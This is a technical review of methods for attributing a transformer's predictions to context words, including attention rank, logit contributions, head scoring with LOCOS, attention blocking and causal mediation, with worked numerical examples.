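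One step of the random walk gives the ordinary attention weights. Two steps include the positions that those positions attend to. After enough steps, the probability of being at each position usually settles to the same value, whatever the starting point. Erel and colleagues call these final probabilities TokenRank, after PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links. As in PageRank, they can add a small chance of jumping to a random position, which guarantees a single stable ranking.

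Averaging the matrix equally with the identity matrix slows the process but does not change the final ranking, so TokenRank avoids the assumption that causes serious problems for rollout. But the model calculates new attention weights at each layer instead of applying one layer's weights repeatedly, so TokenRank measures a token's importance within one matrix and does not trace information through the network.

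All the tests used images, where the tokens represent patches of a picture:

- **Outlining objects.** On 4,276 images, two steps of the chain gave an accuracy of 84.1%, compared with 83.1% for the best earlier method. They did better on a second measure (94.3 against 90.5) and slightly worse on a third (70.2 against 71.0).
- **Recognising images from attention maps.** Simple classifiers trained on TokenRank maps beat classifiers trained on total incoming attention for all three models tested, by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points.
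- **Hiding important tokens.** Hiding the tokens that TokenRank ranked highest damaged image classifiers more than hiding tokens chosen in other ways. The advantage was clear in one family of models and tiny in the other three.
- **Generating images.** TokenRank improved an existing guidance method on all three quality measures, although on two of them the image generator did better with no guidance at all.

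Applying this to a language model is harder because the first token can attend only to itself. Suppose the first token is "honey", and in one matrix "bees" attends to "honey" with weight 0.6 and to itself with 0.4, while "make" attends to "honey" with 0.1, to "bees" with 0.7 and to itself with 0.2. Starting from "make", the probability of being at "honey" would be 0.10 after one step, 0.54 after two and 0.80 after three, and it would approach 1 with more steps. Random jumps would keep it below 1, but the first token would still have a large advantage unrelated to its meaning.

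### Words that collect context

A position can hold and relay information even if its word has little meaning of its own. In *Exploring Attention Attractors in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied tokens that receive unusually high attention from later tokens. In Llama 2 7B, these were often "the", full stops and line breaks in the early layers, and often apostrophes in deeper layers.

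Wang and colleagues ran the model on 232 texts of 4,096 tokens. High-attention tokens spread their own attention more evenly over the preceding text, while other tokens attended mostly to their neighbours. The researchers also calculated a saliency score for each link between two positions by multiplying the attention weight by how strongly the prediction error responds to that weight. Links from the context into high-attention tokens, and from those tokens to the positions where the model makes predictions, scored higher than links between other tokens. The researchers conclude that high-attention tokens gather information from the context and pass it on.

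The second saliency result follows partly from the method, because the score includes the attention weight and the researchers had selected these tokens for receiving high attention. The scores also measure each link separately, so they don't show that the information entering a token is the same information that later leaves it.

A second experiment gets around some of these problems. The researchers deleted the stored keys and values of all tokens except the first four and those belonging to the 256 most common types, which removed about half of the context. The remaining tokens had already read the full text, so they could still hold information from the words that were gone. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

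| Task | Full context | Common tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 90.3 | 89.4 |
| Summaries of dialogues (SAMSum) | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| Questions that combine several documents (HotpotQA) | 44.9 | 23.2 |
| Sorting questions into categories (TREC) | 73.5 | 5.0 |

The model kept most of its performance on some tasks, which suggests that common tokens store some information from the text before them. The trivia result is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned many of the answers in training. On TREC, the researchers had deleted the category labels, which often served as collecting tokens. So a collecting token can also be a word that carries meaning.

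Attention to "the" or to a comma can carry information about other words, so an attention-rank test that leaves out very common words could miss information that passes through them.

### How a second "John" leads to "Mary"

The classic example of steering comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one of them, Mary and John go to the store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", so the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

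The researchers traced the result back through 26 heads. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" or to the word after it. They record that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.
2. At the end of the sentence, four other heads attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and pick up this record.
3. Their output changes the queries of a third group, the name movers, so that these heads attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".
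4. The name movers attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy it into the output.

The researchers tested the third step by replacing the four heads' input to the name movers' queries with the same heads' output on sentences containing three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads pass on both the identity and the position of the repeated name, and the position matters more. A head can therefore redirect another head's attention by passing on a word's position without its identity.

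A direct attention-rank test on the name movers would rank "Mary" highly and correctly identify it as the word they copied. But it would miss the second "John", which is a large part of why they copied "Mary" and not "John". The same test would give "Mary" a low rank on the four heads in step 2, although those heads helped produce it.

Repeating "Mary" can make the model less likely to write it. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", both names appeared more than once, and the share of cases in which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they added another "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. The extra "Mary" gave the model another copy to attend to, but it also meant that repetition no longer distinguished the two names.

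The account is incomplete. On their own, the 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's average score gap between the two names. But when the researchers switched off all the name movers, the gap fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. The researchers also found combinations of heads whose removal affected the full model and the 26-head version very differently. They did not work out what the feed-forward networks contribute, although the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first layer.

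### Copying a name in Qwen3-8B

The experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the words around a name can steer a much newer model in a similar way. They put 100 names, half one token long and half two tokens long, into five short prompts. One prompt stated that a name was printed on a badge and asked what the name was. Another asked which item in a list was a person's name. The model, the base version of Qwen3-8B, always generated the most probable next token.

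The researchers stopped the other words from attending to the name by setting those attention weights to zero after the softmax, so the weights on the remaining words did not increase at that step. The position generating the answer could still attend to the name.

Almost half of the answers now referred to the right person by a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". Information about who the person was apparently still reached the position that generated the answer, but the model often failed to reproduce the exact tokens. All the names were famous, so the model could recover another form from memory, which it could not do with an unknown name.

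Wrong answers were most common in the two prompts where the cut also reduced later attention to the name, and restoring that attention made the model name the right person again in almost every case. In the other three prompts, including the badge prompt, that attention hardly changed, but some answers still gave the name in a different form. Two runs can therefore have similar attention to the name even when one copies it exactly and the other changes its form.

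The surrounding words affected the answer even when they could attend to the name in only two of the model's 36 layers. He and colleagues restored this attention in the two prompts with the most errors, and exact copying improved substantially whether they chose layers 5–6, 12–13 or 19–20, with layers 5–6 working best overall. The position writing the answer used its own attention to the name much later. Cutting that attention in the first half of the layers caused few or no wrong answers, while cutting it in parts of the second half caused many. An early step can therefore affect whether a late head copies correctly, even if it never acts on the output directly.

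The researchers reversed the cut to test whether the surrounding words passed the name along or guided attention to it. They let the surrounding words attend to the name but blocked the position that generates the answer from doing so. Almost every answer was then wrong, so in these prompts the other words mostly guided attention rather than storing the name.

The exception was an accurate description closely tied to the person, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". Adding one substantially raised the number of correct answers, although most were still wrong. "A physicist" fits Newton equally well, so the description alone could not have identified Einstein, and its position must have held some information from the name. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that each was false.

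## How can each context word's contribution be read off from the model's internals?

He et al. found steering in Qwen3-8B by cutting attention links and running the model again. Other researchers leave the model unchanged, record what it computes in one ordinary run (a forward pass), and divide the result among the context words. This takes much less compute than repeated runs, and most of these methods give a separate figure for each candidate word, which attention weights cannot do.

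### When attended words cancel out

A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, so a word's effect on the output depends on its vector's length and direction as well as its attention weight. In this invented example, a head attends to three words, and each word's vector has two entries.

| Word read | Attention weight | Vector written | Weight × vector | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
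| patient | 0.4 | (3, 1) | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| hospital | 0.4 | (−3, 1) | (−1.2, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| doctor | 0.2 | (0, 6) | (0, 1.2) | 0.6 |
| **Whole head** | 1.0 | | (0, 2.0) | 1.0 |

"Doctor" gets the least attention but supplies 60% of the output. Its vector is the longest, and the first entries of the other two vectors cancel each other.

The last column uses the measure from *Contribution Weights*:

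contribution weight = aⱼ × (‖wⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(wⱼ, o)

Here o is the head's output, and the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contribution weights of all positions sum to 1, although some can be negative. A second version compares each vector with the combined output of all the heads in a layer.

The paper tested this second version on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by setting some words' written vectors to zero. Removing the words with the highest contribution weights generally harmed the models' predictions more than removing the most attended words. Removing the lowest-ranked words did less harm. Multiplying attention by vector length improved on attention alone, but adding direction helped most. The tests did not remove the first token or others like it, because models break down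 without them.

In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution weights for tokens after the first. Attention and length together explained 58%, and attention and direction 83%. The first token received 71% of the attention on average but made only 14% of the contribution. (The paper prints identical figures for a 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a mistake.)

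A token can have a function even when its contribution is small. The first token's vector tends to point slightly away from the others, and the model's predictions got steadily worse as the researchers shrank that vector. They argue that it cancels the small, noisy contributions of many weakly attended words.

However, contribution weights, like attention weights, are the same for every candidate word. If the output vector of "doctor" in the example were (1, 0), "patient" would add 1.2 to the logit of "doctor" and "hospital" would subtract 1.2. The earlier "doctor" would add nothing, even though it supplies 60% of the head's output.

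### Tracing a score back to the input words

In 2023, Ferrando and colleagues calculated each position's contribution to a particular candidate's logit, then estimated which input words had contributed to each position in earlier layers.

In their example the candidate is "time", as in "once upon a time". In one layer, two positions add 10 and 4 to its logit. Half of the first position's vector comes from "upon", as does a quarter of the second's, so "upon" receives

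10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6

The final score for "upon" is the sum of these amounts over all layers.

The method calculates shares by multiplying the layers together, as in attention rollout, but it uses distances between vectors instead of attention weights. *Contribution Weights* argues that a distance doesn't show whether a vector reinforces or opposes the output. The method also assumes that a word's share of a position's vector equals its share of what that position adds to the logit. If 30% of the vector at "nurse" comes from "hospital", then "hospital" gets 30% of the credit for what "nurse" adds to the logit for "doctor", even if "hospital" was responsible for all of it.

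Ferrando and colleagues first tested the method on grammar. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a higher probability than "have", and the method traces this preference mainly to "report", the noun the verb must agree with. Across six fairly small models, the method identified the grammatically relevant word more consistently than gradient-based scores or deleting words one at a time. Tracing contributions back to the input helped most when the relevant word was far from the predicted word.

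Agreement with grammar is only indirect evidence, since a model could produce "has" for some other reason. The researchers recommend using the method alongside other debugging tools.

Their translation experiment is more informative, because translation models can rarely copy the word they attend to. The experiment used 508 German-English sentence pairs in which people had marked the matching words. The table gives each method's error rate in its best layer, with 0 meaning perfect agreement with the annotators.

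| Method | Two-language model | Multilingual model (M2M) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 48.6% | 96.4% |
| Distances between vectors | 38.8% | 36.4% |
| Contributions to the written word's logit | 26.0% | 27.3% |

In M2M, attention weights almost never identified the source word a person would have chosen, but logit contributions usually did. Most of that improvement came from using the vectors, and a smaller part came from measuring their effect on the particular word.

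### Splitting the whole network by input word

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, divided up the feed-forward networks as well. At each position they kept a separate vector for every input word, plus one for constant terms that belong to no word. These parts always add up to the model's actual vector. In each layer, they updated the parts as follows:

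1. For normalisation, they divided every part by the same number, which they calculated from the full vector.
2. For attention, they applied the weights that the model had actually used to each part separately.
3. For the feed-forward network, they replaced the non-linear function with its tangent line at the actual input. The line's slope multiplies each part, and its intercept goes to the constant term.

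After the last layer, the logit of a candidate y is a sum with one term per input word:

logit(y) = Σₖ zₖ(y) + b(y)

Here zₖ(y) is the contribution of word k and b(y) is the constant term. To measure the importance of a word, Oh and Schuler subtracted its term from the logits of all candidates and calculated how much the log-probability of the next word fell:

ΔLP = log₂ P(y) − log₂ P(y without word k's terms)

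In the single-head "doctor" example, ΔLP would be 1.6 for "patient" and 0.4 for the earlier "doctor", assuming the rivals' scores stayed the same.

If the position of "nurse" took in information from "hospital" and passed it on, this method counts that contribution towards "hospital". The terms add up exactly to the model's logits, but a term doesn't necessarily equal how much the logits would change without its word, because the attention weights, divisors and slopes all come from a run that included the word.

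Oh and Schuler applied the method to a version of OPT with 125 million parameters. Across about 189 million token pairs, ΔLP correlated only weakly with the average attention weight in any layer. The correlation was strongest in the first layer, before attention had mixed information between positions.

They then studied which kinds of words matter most. For each of 162,882 predicted words, they took the context word with the highest ΔLP and tested which properties of the context word and predicted word together predicted the size of that ΔLP. Two of the properties were versions of PMI, the measure of co-occurrence.

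| Property of the word pair | Effect on ΔLP per standard deviation | Gain in log-likelihood when added |
|---|---|---|
| PMI as neighbours | 1.22 | 6,151 |
| PMI in the same document | 1.29 | 3,195 |
| Grammatical link | 1.06 | 1,982 |
| Reference to the same thing | 0.12 | 26 |

Oh and Schuler conclude that the model relies mainly on words that often occur together, as when "wedding" predicts "groom" or "medical" predicts "hospital". This is some of the best evidence that associated words contribute to ordinary predictions, because they used natural text and traced each word's influence through the whole network.

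However, co-occurrence's lead over grammar is smaller than it looks in the last column. Each gain is only what a property adds to those already in the model, and the two PMI measures were added first. In the final model, a grammatical link has nearly as large an effect as either PMI measure.

When the model had to predict the main word of a phrase and that word had already appeared, its earlier occurrence contributed substantially. Among phrases built around a singular proper noun, 69% repeated their main noun from an earlier mention, and the most important context word belonged to an earlier mention of the same person or thing 61% of the time. For personal pronouns, the most important context word belonged to an earlier mention only 27% of the time, while always choosing the most recent pronoun would have found one 37% of the time.

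When a small model repeats a name, the main source often seems to be the earlier occurrence rather than association. This doesn't validate the direct attention-rank test, though, because ΔLP includes everything the earlier name contributed through other positions, which the test would miss.

### Scoring heads by what they write

Gema and colleagues designed Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) to find heads that work out an answer from the meaning of a passage. They tested it on NoLiMa, a benchmark where each question is about a fact planted in a long text but is worded differently from that fact. The earlier example, in which a model reads about the Eiffel Tower and has to answer "Yuki", is this kind of question.

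LOCOS scores each head in three steps:

1. Whenever the model writes a correct answer token, calculate what the head adds to that token's logit from each position.
2. Add up the contributions from the planted passage. Then add up the contributions from the rest of the text, scale the total down to the length of the passage, and subtract it.
3. Average the result over all answer tokens, using only trials in which the model got more than half of the answer right.

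The paper illustrates this with made-up numbers. The text has 3,000 tokens, 12 of them in the planted passage. The head gives a weight of only 0.08 to "Kiasma", a museum mentioned in the passage, but that token adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki" through the head. The whole passage adds 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the contrast is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47.

In this illustration, over 90% of what the head adds to "Yuki" comes from outside the passage. The contrast removes most of this because a head that adds to "Yuki" wherever it attends is not retrieving anything. That is reasonable for finding retrieval heads, but a LOCOS score therefore does not measure how much of the logit came from the passage.

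The score also sums over all the words in the passage. If "Yuki" is one of them, a head that copies the name will score well too. LOCOS can therefore find heads that a copying test misses, but a high score alone doesn't show that a head works by association.

### Does the score find the heads that matter?

Gema and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads in six models: three sizes of Qwen3, two of Gemma 3, and OLMo-3.1-32B. They did this by replacing each head's query with its average query, so that the text no longer determined where the head attended. They then used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared sequences of words, to measure how well the models' answers matched the correct ones. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on 800 new trials.

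| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads switched off | 0.401 |
| At random | at least 0.358 |
| Retrieval score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Retrieval score on a literal needle test | 0.292 |
| Attention-only contrast | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Switching off just five LOCOS heads lowered the score to 0.321, while switching off the top five heads from the literal needle test left it at 0.406. With 50 LOCOS heads off, five of the six models scored close to zero, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.077.

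The most important comparison is with the attention-only contrast, which follows the same three steps as LOCOS but uses attention weights instead of logit contributions. Any difference between the two comes from accounting for what the heads write. With Qwen3-8B on NoLiMa, moving from the retrieval score to the attention-only contrast lowered ROUGE-L by 0.189, and moving on to LOCOS lowered it by another 0.148. More than half of the improvement therefore came from comparing the whole passage with the rest of the text instead of looking for matching tokens.

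The benefit of including what heads write also varied between models:

- LOCOS did clearly better on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B. On Qwen3-32B, the scores with 50 heads off were 0.077 for LOCOS and 0.346 for the attention-only version.
- The two did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.
- The attention-only version did better on Gemma-3-27B with 20 or 50 heads off. With 20 off, it lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

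Attention weights can therefore work well for finding retrieval heads if researchers sum them over the right passage. Using what the heads write as well made the results more reliable. LOCOS, which does this, was the only method that caused a severe drop in all six models.

### Controls

LOCOS selects heads that add to the right answer's logit, so switching them off might hurt performance whether or not they retrieve anything. To check this, Gema and colleagues switched off the 50 heads with the lowest LOCOS scores, all negative, and performance stayed close to normal. They argue that these heads also contribute strongly to the right answer, but from outside the passage, so contributing to the answer doesn't by itself make a head important.

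The control is useful but not decisive, because a head can also have a negative score if it lowers the answer's logit when it reads the passage. Nobody would expect removing such a head to make the model worse.

A second set of controls tested whether the LOCOS heads were important for everything. With these heads turned off, the models did about as well as before at naming the country a city belongs to, answering popular trivia questions, and adding or subtracting two numbers. In every model, the gap between the damage to retrieval and the damage to these tasks was larger for LOCOS than for the other methods.

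Switching off the LOCOS heads also harmed literal copying in five of the six models, although less than it harmed performance on NoLiMa, so the heads are not specific to answers that need interpretation. Many of them probably contribute to both kinds of answer.

The heads also mattered on two benchmarks that weren't used to select them. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong questions are about where an object ended up after a series of moves. On Qwen3-8B, switching off 50 LOCOS heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. But switching off LOCOS heads lowered accuracy the most in only 6 of the 12 combinations of six models and two benchmarks. On MuSiQue, switching off heads chosen by the retrieval score lowered accuracy more in both Gemma models and OLMo, so copying heads seem to matter there too.

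### Comparing a head with a pure copier

Copying a word can also raise the scores of words with similar output vectors, and *The Intrusion Pathway* includes a test that separates this side effect from genuine association. The researchers put an irrelevant statement, such as "Computers are useful", before a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is". In each of five models, they chose ten heads that tend to copy the words they attend to. They then calculated what each head would write if it did nothing but copy:

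copying reference = c × Σⱼ aⱼ u(xⱼ)

The sum runs over the statement's content words. Here u(xⱼ) is the output vector of the word at position j, and c is a single number that sets the overall strength of copying. The researchers measured how strongly the head's actual output favoured words associated with those it attended to, excluding the attended words themselves. They then subtracted the same measurement for the reference.

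In all five models, the actual output favoured associated words more than the reference did. The excess ranged from 0.008 in Mistral-7B to 0.161 in GPT-2 XL, with a 95% confidence interval above zero in each model. Random heads from the same layers showed almost no excess or a negative one. So heads selected for copying also favour associated words, by more than the similarity of output vectors explains.

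Copying accounted for only a small part of these heads' output. The cosine between their output and the attention-weighted mixture of copied words was between 0.03 and 0.25. The associations in the output were also not much like those stored at the position of "computers", so the heads were not just passing on everything the model had linked to that word.

When the researchers removed part of the association from the heads' output, the logit of the right answer changed by no more than 0.024 in any model. This is weak evidence that association is unimportant, because the edit was small, reducing the association output by at most 0.016, and because an answer such as "Berlin" has little to do with computers. Tracking the logits of words related to computers would have been a better test.

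### Where support for an earlier word comes from

The paper also measured how much support for words already in the text comes from other positions. It used a different set of 20 heads per model, which attend to the irrelevant statement and contribute less to the right answer when the statement is present. Adding the statement raised these heads' direct contribution to the logits of the statement's words, such as "Computers". The researchers separated the increase that came from positions inside the statement from the increase that came from all other positions.

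| Model | Total increase | From inside the statement | Share from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.15 | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.32 | 2.19 | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.21 | 1.51 | 68% |
| GPT-2 XL | 7.08 | 5.22 | 74% |

About half of the extra support for the statement's words in Llama, and about two thirds in Mistral, came from positions outside the statement. A test that measured only attention to the earlier words would have missed all of the support from outside the statement. The same-token share could be even lower than the last column suggests, because one word of the statement can also support another.

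These results fit the argument that attention to other words can support an earlier word, but they don't show what path the information took. Most of the contribution from outside the statement came from the question's words, which follow the statement, so their positions could have taken in information from "Computers" and relayed it. The total increases in Llama and Mistral were small, at about 0.3 summed over 20 heads. In the other three models, most of the support came from inside the statement. The experiment measured changes in logits, not whether a model went on to repeat "Computers".

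### What a single run leaves out

The methods differ in which indirect effects they include.

| Method | Relays through other positions | Feed-forward networks | Steering of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contribution Weights* | no | no | no |
| Ferrando and colleagues | approximately | not divided by word | no |
| Oh and Schuler | yes | yes, with fixed slopes | no |
| LOCOS | no | no | no |

LOCOS relies on the direct path, so it ignores what later layers do to a head's output. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for this with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that estimates how the remaining layers will change a vector. In Gemma-3-27B, most of the high-scoring heads were still in the later layers, but two heads in layer 11 joined them only after the correction. The corrected scores closed much of the gap with the attention-only version when many heads were turned off. They were worse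 than the original scores at choosing the first few heads, so relying on the direct path does not fully explain why LOCOS did poorly on this model.

LOCOS was also compared with a method that includes the effects of later layers. This method runs the model with the planted passage and again without it, copies one head's output from the first run into the second, and measures how far the right answer recovers. Only two of the ten most important heads by this method were among LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B, and only three in Gemma-3-12B. LOCOS may be wrong about some individual heads, or other heads may do the same job, so that changing one at a time has little effect. In either case, LOCOS's scores are more reliable for choosing a group of heads than for judging a single one.

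None of the four methods measures what determined the attention weights, so they can miss a large effect. In GPT-2 XL, adding the irrelevant statement "Computers are useful" reduced the 20 heads' direct support for the right answer by 2.95, but positions inside the statement accounted for only 0.04 of that. Almost all the rest came from smaller contributions by the words of the question, while the heads moved about a quarter of their attention to the statement. A per-position account would therefore attribute almost none of the loss to the statement, even though adding it caused the loss.

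## How can indirect influence be measured by intervening on the model?

The researchers could attribute GPT-2 XL's weaker support for the right answer to the statement "Computers are useful" because they had run the model with and without it. Interventions extend this comparison to any part of a model. Researchers change one thing, let the model recompute everything that depends on it, and measure how the output changes.

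| Intervention | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or replace a word | Everything the word contributes, by all three routes | The other words, although deletion moves later words up one position |
| Block an attention link | What one position reads from another | Anything that other positions take from the same word |
| Replace a head's output with its output on another prompt | Everything the head wrote, whichever word it read | The other heads, which may compensate |
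| Patch a single path | What one component sends to one later component | What it sends to all the others |

The study of "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 small used path patching to change only what four heads sent to the name movers' queries.

Replacing a word can reveal indirect influence that per-position contributions miss. *The Intrusion Pathway* tested sequences of the form A B … A, such as "Mary Smith … Mary", where copying heads favour B as the next token. When the researchers replaced the first A with a different token and left B and the final A in place, the copying heads' direct contribution to B typically fell to between 7% and 26% of its original size. In the example, most of the support these heads give "Smith" would therefore depend on the first "Mary", even though they copy "Smith" from its own position.

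### Blocking a link before or after the softmax

A researcher can block an attention link in two places. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax removes one position's contribution and leaves the other weights alone, as He and colleagues did with the links to a name. Setting the score to minus infinity before the softmax also makes the weight zero, but the remaining weights then grow until they sum to 1 again. *WISH* (2026), a method for selecting heads that explain the words of a vision-language model, derives the new weights:

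new aₖ = aₖ / (1 − total weight on the blocked positions)

The difference is large in the "doctor" example, where one head adds 4.95 to the logit of "doctor".

| Blocked word | Gain | Change in logit, blocked after softmax | Change in logit, blocked before softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 6 | −2.10 | −0.57 |
| hospital | 5 | −1.25 | −0.02 |
| nurse | 4 | −0.80 | +0.24 |
| earlier doctor | 10 | −0.80 | −0.44 |
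| all other words | 0 | 0.00 | +0.68 |

Blocking position j before the softmax lowers the logit by

aⱼ × (gⱼ − ḡ) / (1 − aⱼ)

where gⱼ is the gain at that position and ḡ is the head's attention-weighted average gain, here 4.95. "Nurse" has a below-average gain, so blocking it sends attention to words that help more and the logit rises, even though "nurse" was contributing 0.80.

The edit after the softmax measures what a position contributed to the head's output, while the edit before it measures what would happen if the head's attention went to other positions instead. Finding no effect from blocking a link before the softmax therefore does not show that the word contributed nothing.

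*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls the extreme case attention self-repair. Suppose a head gives half its attention to each of two positions with the value 1, and almost none to a third with the value 0. Blocking either of the first two before the softmax moves all the weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only when both are blocked.

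They found at least one case of self-repair in every input, and between 65 and 1,200 per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. The count depends on thresholds they chose to keep the number of cases manageable, so it shows that self-repair is common but doesn't measure how much influence it hides. They also proved that gradients with respect to attention scores nearly vanish in these cases, so gradient-based methods can miss the same words.

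### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, offers precise terms for these comparisons. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, apply it to transformers. Let a be a prompt that contains the word under study and a′ the same prompt with a neutral word instead. Y is the output, such as the logit of "doctor". M is a mediator, any part of the model that the influence might pass through. Y(a, M(a′)) is then the output on the first prompt with the mediator set to its value from the second. The total effect, TE, splits into three parts:

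- TE = Y(a) − Y(a′) = PIE + PDE + INT
- The pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), comes from changing only the mediator.
- The pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), comes from changing everything except the mediator.
- The interaction, INT, is the remainder.

In an invented example, "hospital" affects what a head takes from "nurse" in two ways. It raises the attention weight on "nurse" from 0.10 to 0.20, which is steering, and the gain there from 2.5 to 4, which is relay. With the attention weight as the mediator, there are four possible runs:

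| Prompt that sets the attention weight | Prompt that sets the gain | Contribution to "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | neutral | 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.25 |
| with "hospital" | neutral | 0.20 × 2.5 = 0.50 |
| neutral | with "hospital" | 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 |
| with "hospital" | with "hospital" | 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 |

The total effect is 0.55. Steering alone adds 0.25 and relay alone adds 0.15. The remaining 0.15 comes from their interaction, because extra attention has a larger effect when the gain is also higher.

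"Direct" has yet another meaning here: it covers whatever bypasses the chosen mediator. To measure each route by which "patient" supports "doctor", a researcher would therefore choose a different mediator:

- For the association route, the mediator is what heads at the final position read from "patient" itself.
- For the relay route, it is the vectors at the positions between "patient" and the end.
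- For the steering route, it is the attention weights that later heads give to other words, with the content of those words held fixed.

Researchers estimate an indirect effect in two ways. Denoising runs the neutral prompt and inserts the mediator's value from the full prompt. This gives the PIE, which is 0.25 for steering in the example. Noising runs the full prompt and inserts the mediator's value from the neutral prompt. This gives PIE + INT, which is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40.

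Denoising and noising can give very different scores in real models. On the "Mary" and "John" task in GPT-2 small, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports a score of 2.58 for one name mover by denoising but only 0.29 by noising. It also reports the rank correlation between the two methods across all heads, which was 0.996 on a singular-or-plural task where the paired prompts differed in one word. On the name task, the correlation was 0.51 when the second prompt contained three unrelated names, and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

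Similar prompts reduce the disagreement but can hide part of the mechanism. When the second prompt only swapped the two names, the correlation on the name task in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92. But a noising ranking would then have left all four induction heads out of the top 26, even though one of them ranked second when the names were unrelated. Replacing "patient" with "client" would also test association less strongly than replacing it with "plumber", since "client" may support "doctor" too.

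### A design that would test the argument

A direct test of whether associated words or the earlier "doctor" led the model to repeat it would remove each in turn, then both. It could work as follows:

1. Collect steps at which a model repeated a word whose earlier occurrence ranked low in attention.
2. Choose the associated words from co-occurrence counts in a separate body of text. Choosing them by attention or by their effect on the output would make the test circular.
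3. For each word to remove, pick a control word at a similar distance from the end, with a similar frequency and the same part of speech, but no association with the repeated word.
4. Remove the earlier occurrence, its associates, both, or the controls, and record the repeated word's logit relative to its strongest rivals.

In the "doctor" example, the results would be:

| Words removed | Logit of "doctor" | Change |
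|---|---|---|
| none | 4.95 | |
| earlier "doctor" | 4.51 | −0.44 |
| "patient", "hospital" and "nurse" | 4.00 | −0.95 |
| all four | 0.00 | −4.95 |
| all other words | 5.63 | +0.68 |

The two separate losses add up to 1.39, but removing both groups together produces a loss of 4.95. When one group is removed, the other can receive much of its attention, so a study without the joint condition would badly underestimate the influence of each. Removing unrelated words also changes the logit, as the last row shows, so a researcher should compare each loss with the change under matched removal, not with zero.

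If the argument is right, removing the associates should lower the word's probability more than removing their controls does, even when the earlier occurrence is already gone. If removing a low-ranked earlier occurrence lowers the probability much more than removing its control, the rank test missed its influence for another reason, such as copying in a different head. If no removal has much effect, the word probably came from what the model learned in training or from the grammar of the sentence. Link blocking could then separate the routes.

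*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) is a precedent from before transformers became the standard language models. It tested how removing words from the context of LSTMs affected perplexity, a measure of prediction error. When a word's only earlier occurrence was more than 50 tokens back, removing just that word raised perplexity by 2%, while removing all the distant context raised it by 12%. When the word had also occurred nearby, removing it raised perplexity by almost 9%, compared with about 3.5% for removing all the distant context.

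So distant text helped predict a word in ways that did not depend on the word's own earlier occurrence. However, the larger removal took out up to 250 tokens, including words with no particular association to the target, and there was no control of the same size. The researchers also replaced the target with a word of the same part of speech and similar frequency, which is close to the matching needed here.

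*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) includes a control for attention links. It blocked the name of a cultural identity from attending to an associated item, then did the same for an identity not associated with the item. If the heads connect the associated pair, only the first block should reduce the model's preference. The researchers also repeated the experiment 100 times to estimate what changes to expect by chance.

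### Redundant words and Shapley values

Suppose either "patient" or "nurse" alone adds 4 to the logit of "doctor", and having both adds nothing more. Removing one leaves the logit unchanged, which suggests that neither matters, but removing both lowers it by 4. Edin and colleagues compare this to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, where stopping one of two soldiers would not save the prisoner, but both are responsible.

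Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit by adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each word adds. "Patient" and "nurse" each add 4 when they come first and 0 when they come second, so each has a value of 2.

| Case | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 4 | 2 |
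| Both words are needed | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Shapley values are the same in the two cases, so they are most informative alongside the separate and joint losses.

Shapley values also measure something different from per-position contributions. If the three associates in the "doctor" example count as one unit, the earlier "doctor" has a Shapley value of 2.22, or 45% of the logit, although it supplied only 16% in the original run. The higher figure includes what "doctor" could add if the associates were absent and it received their attention.

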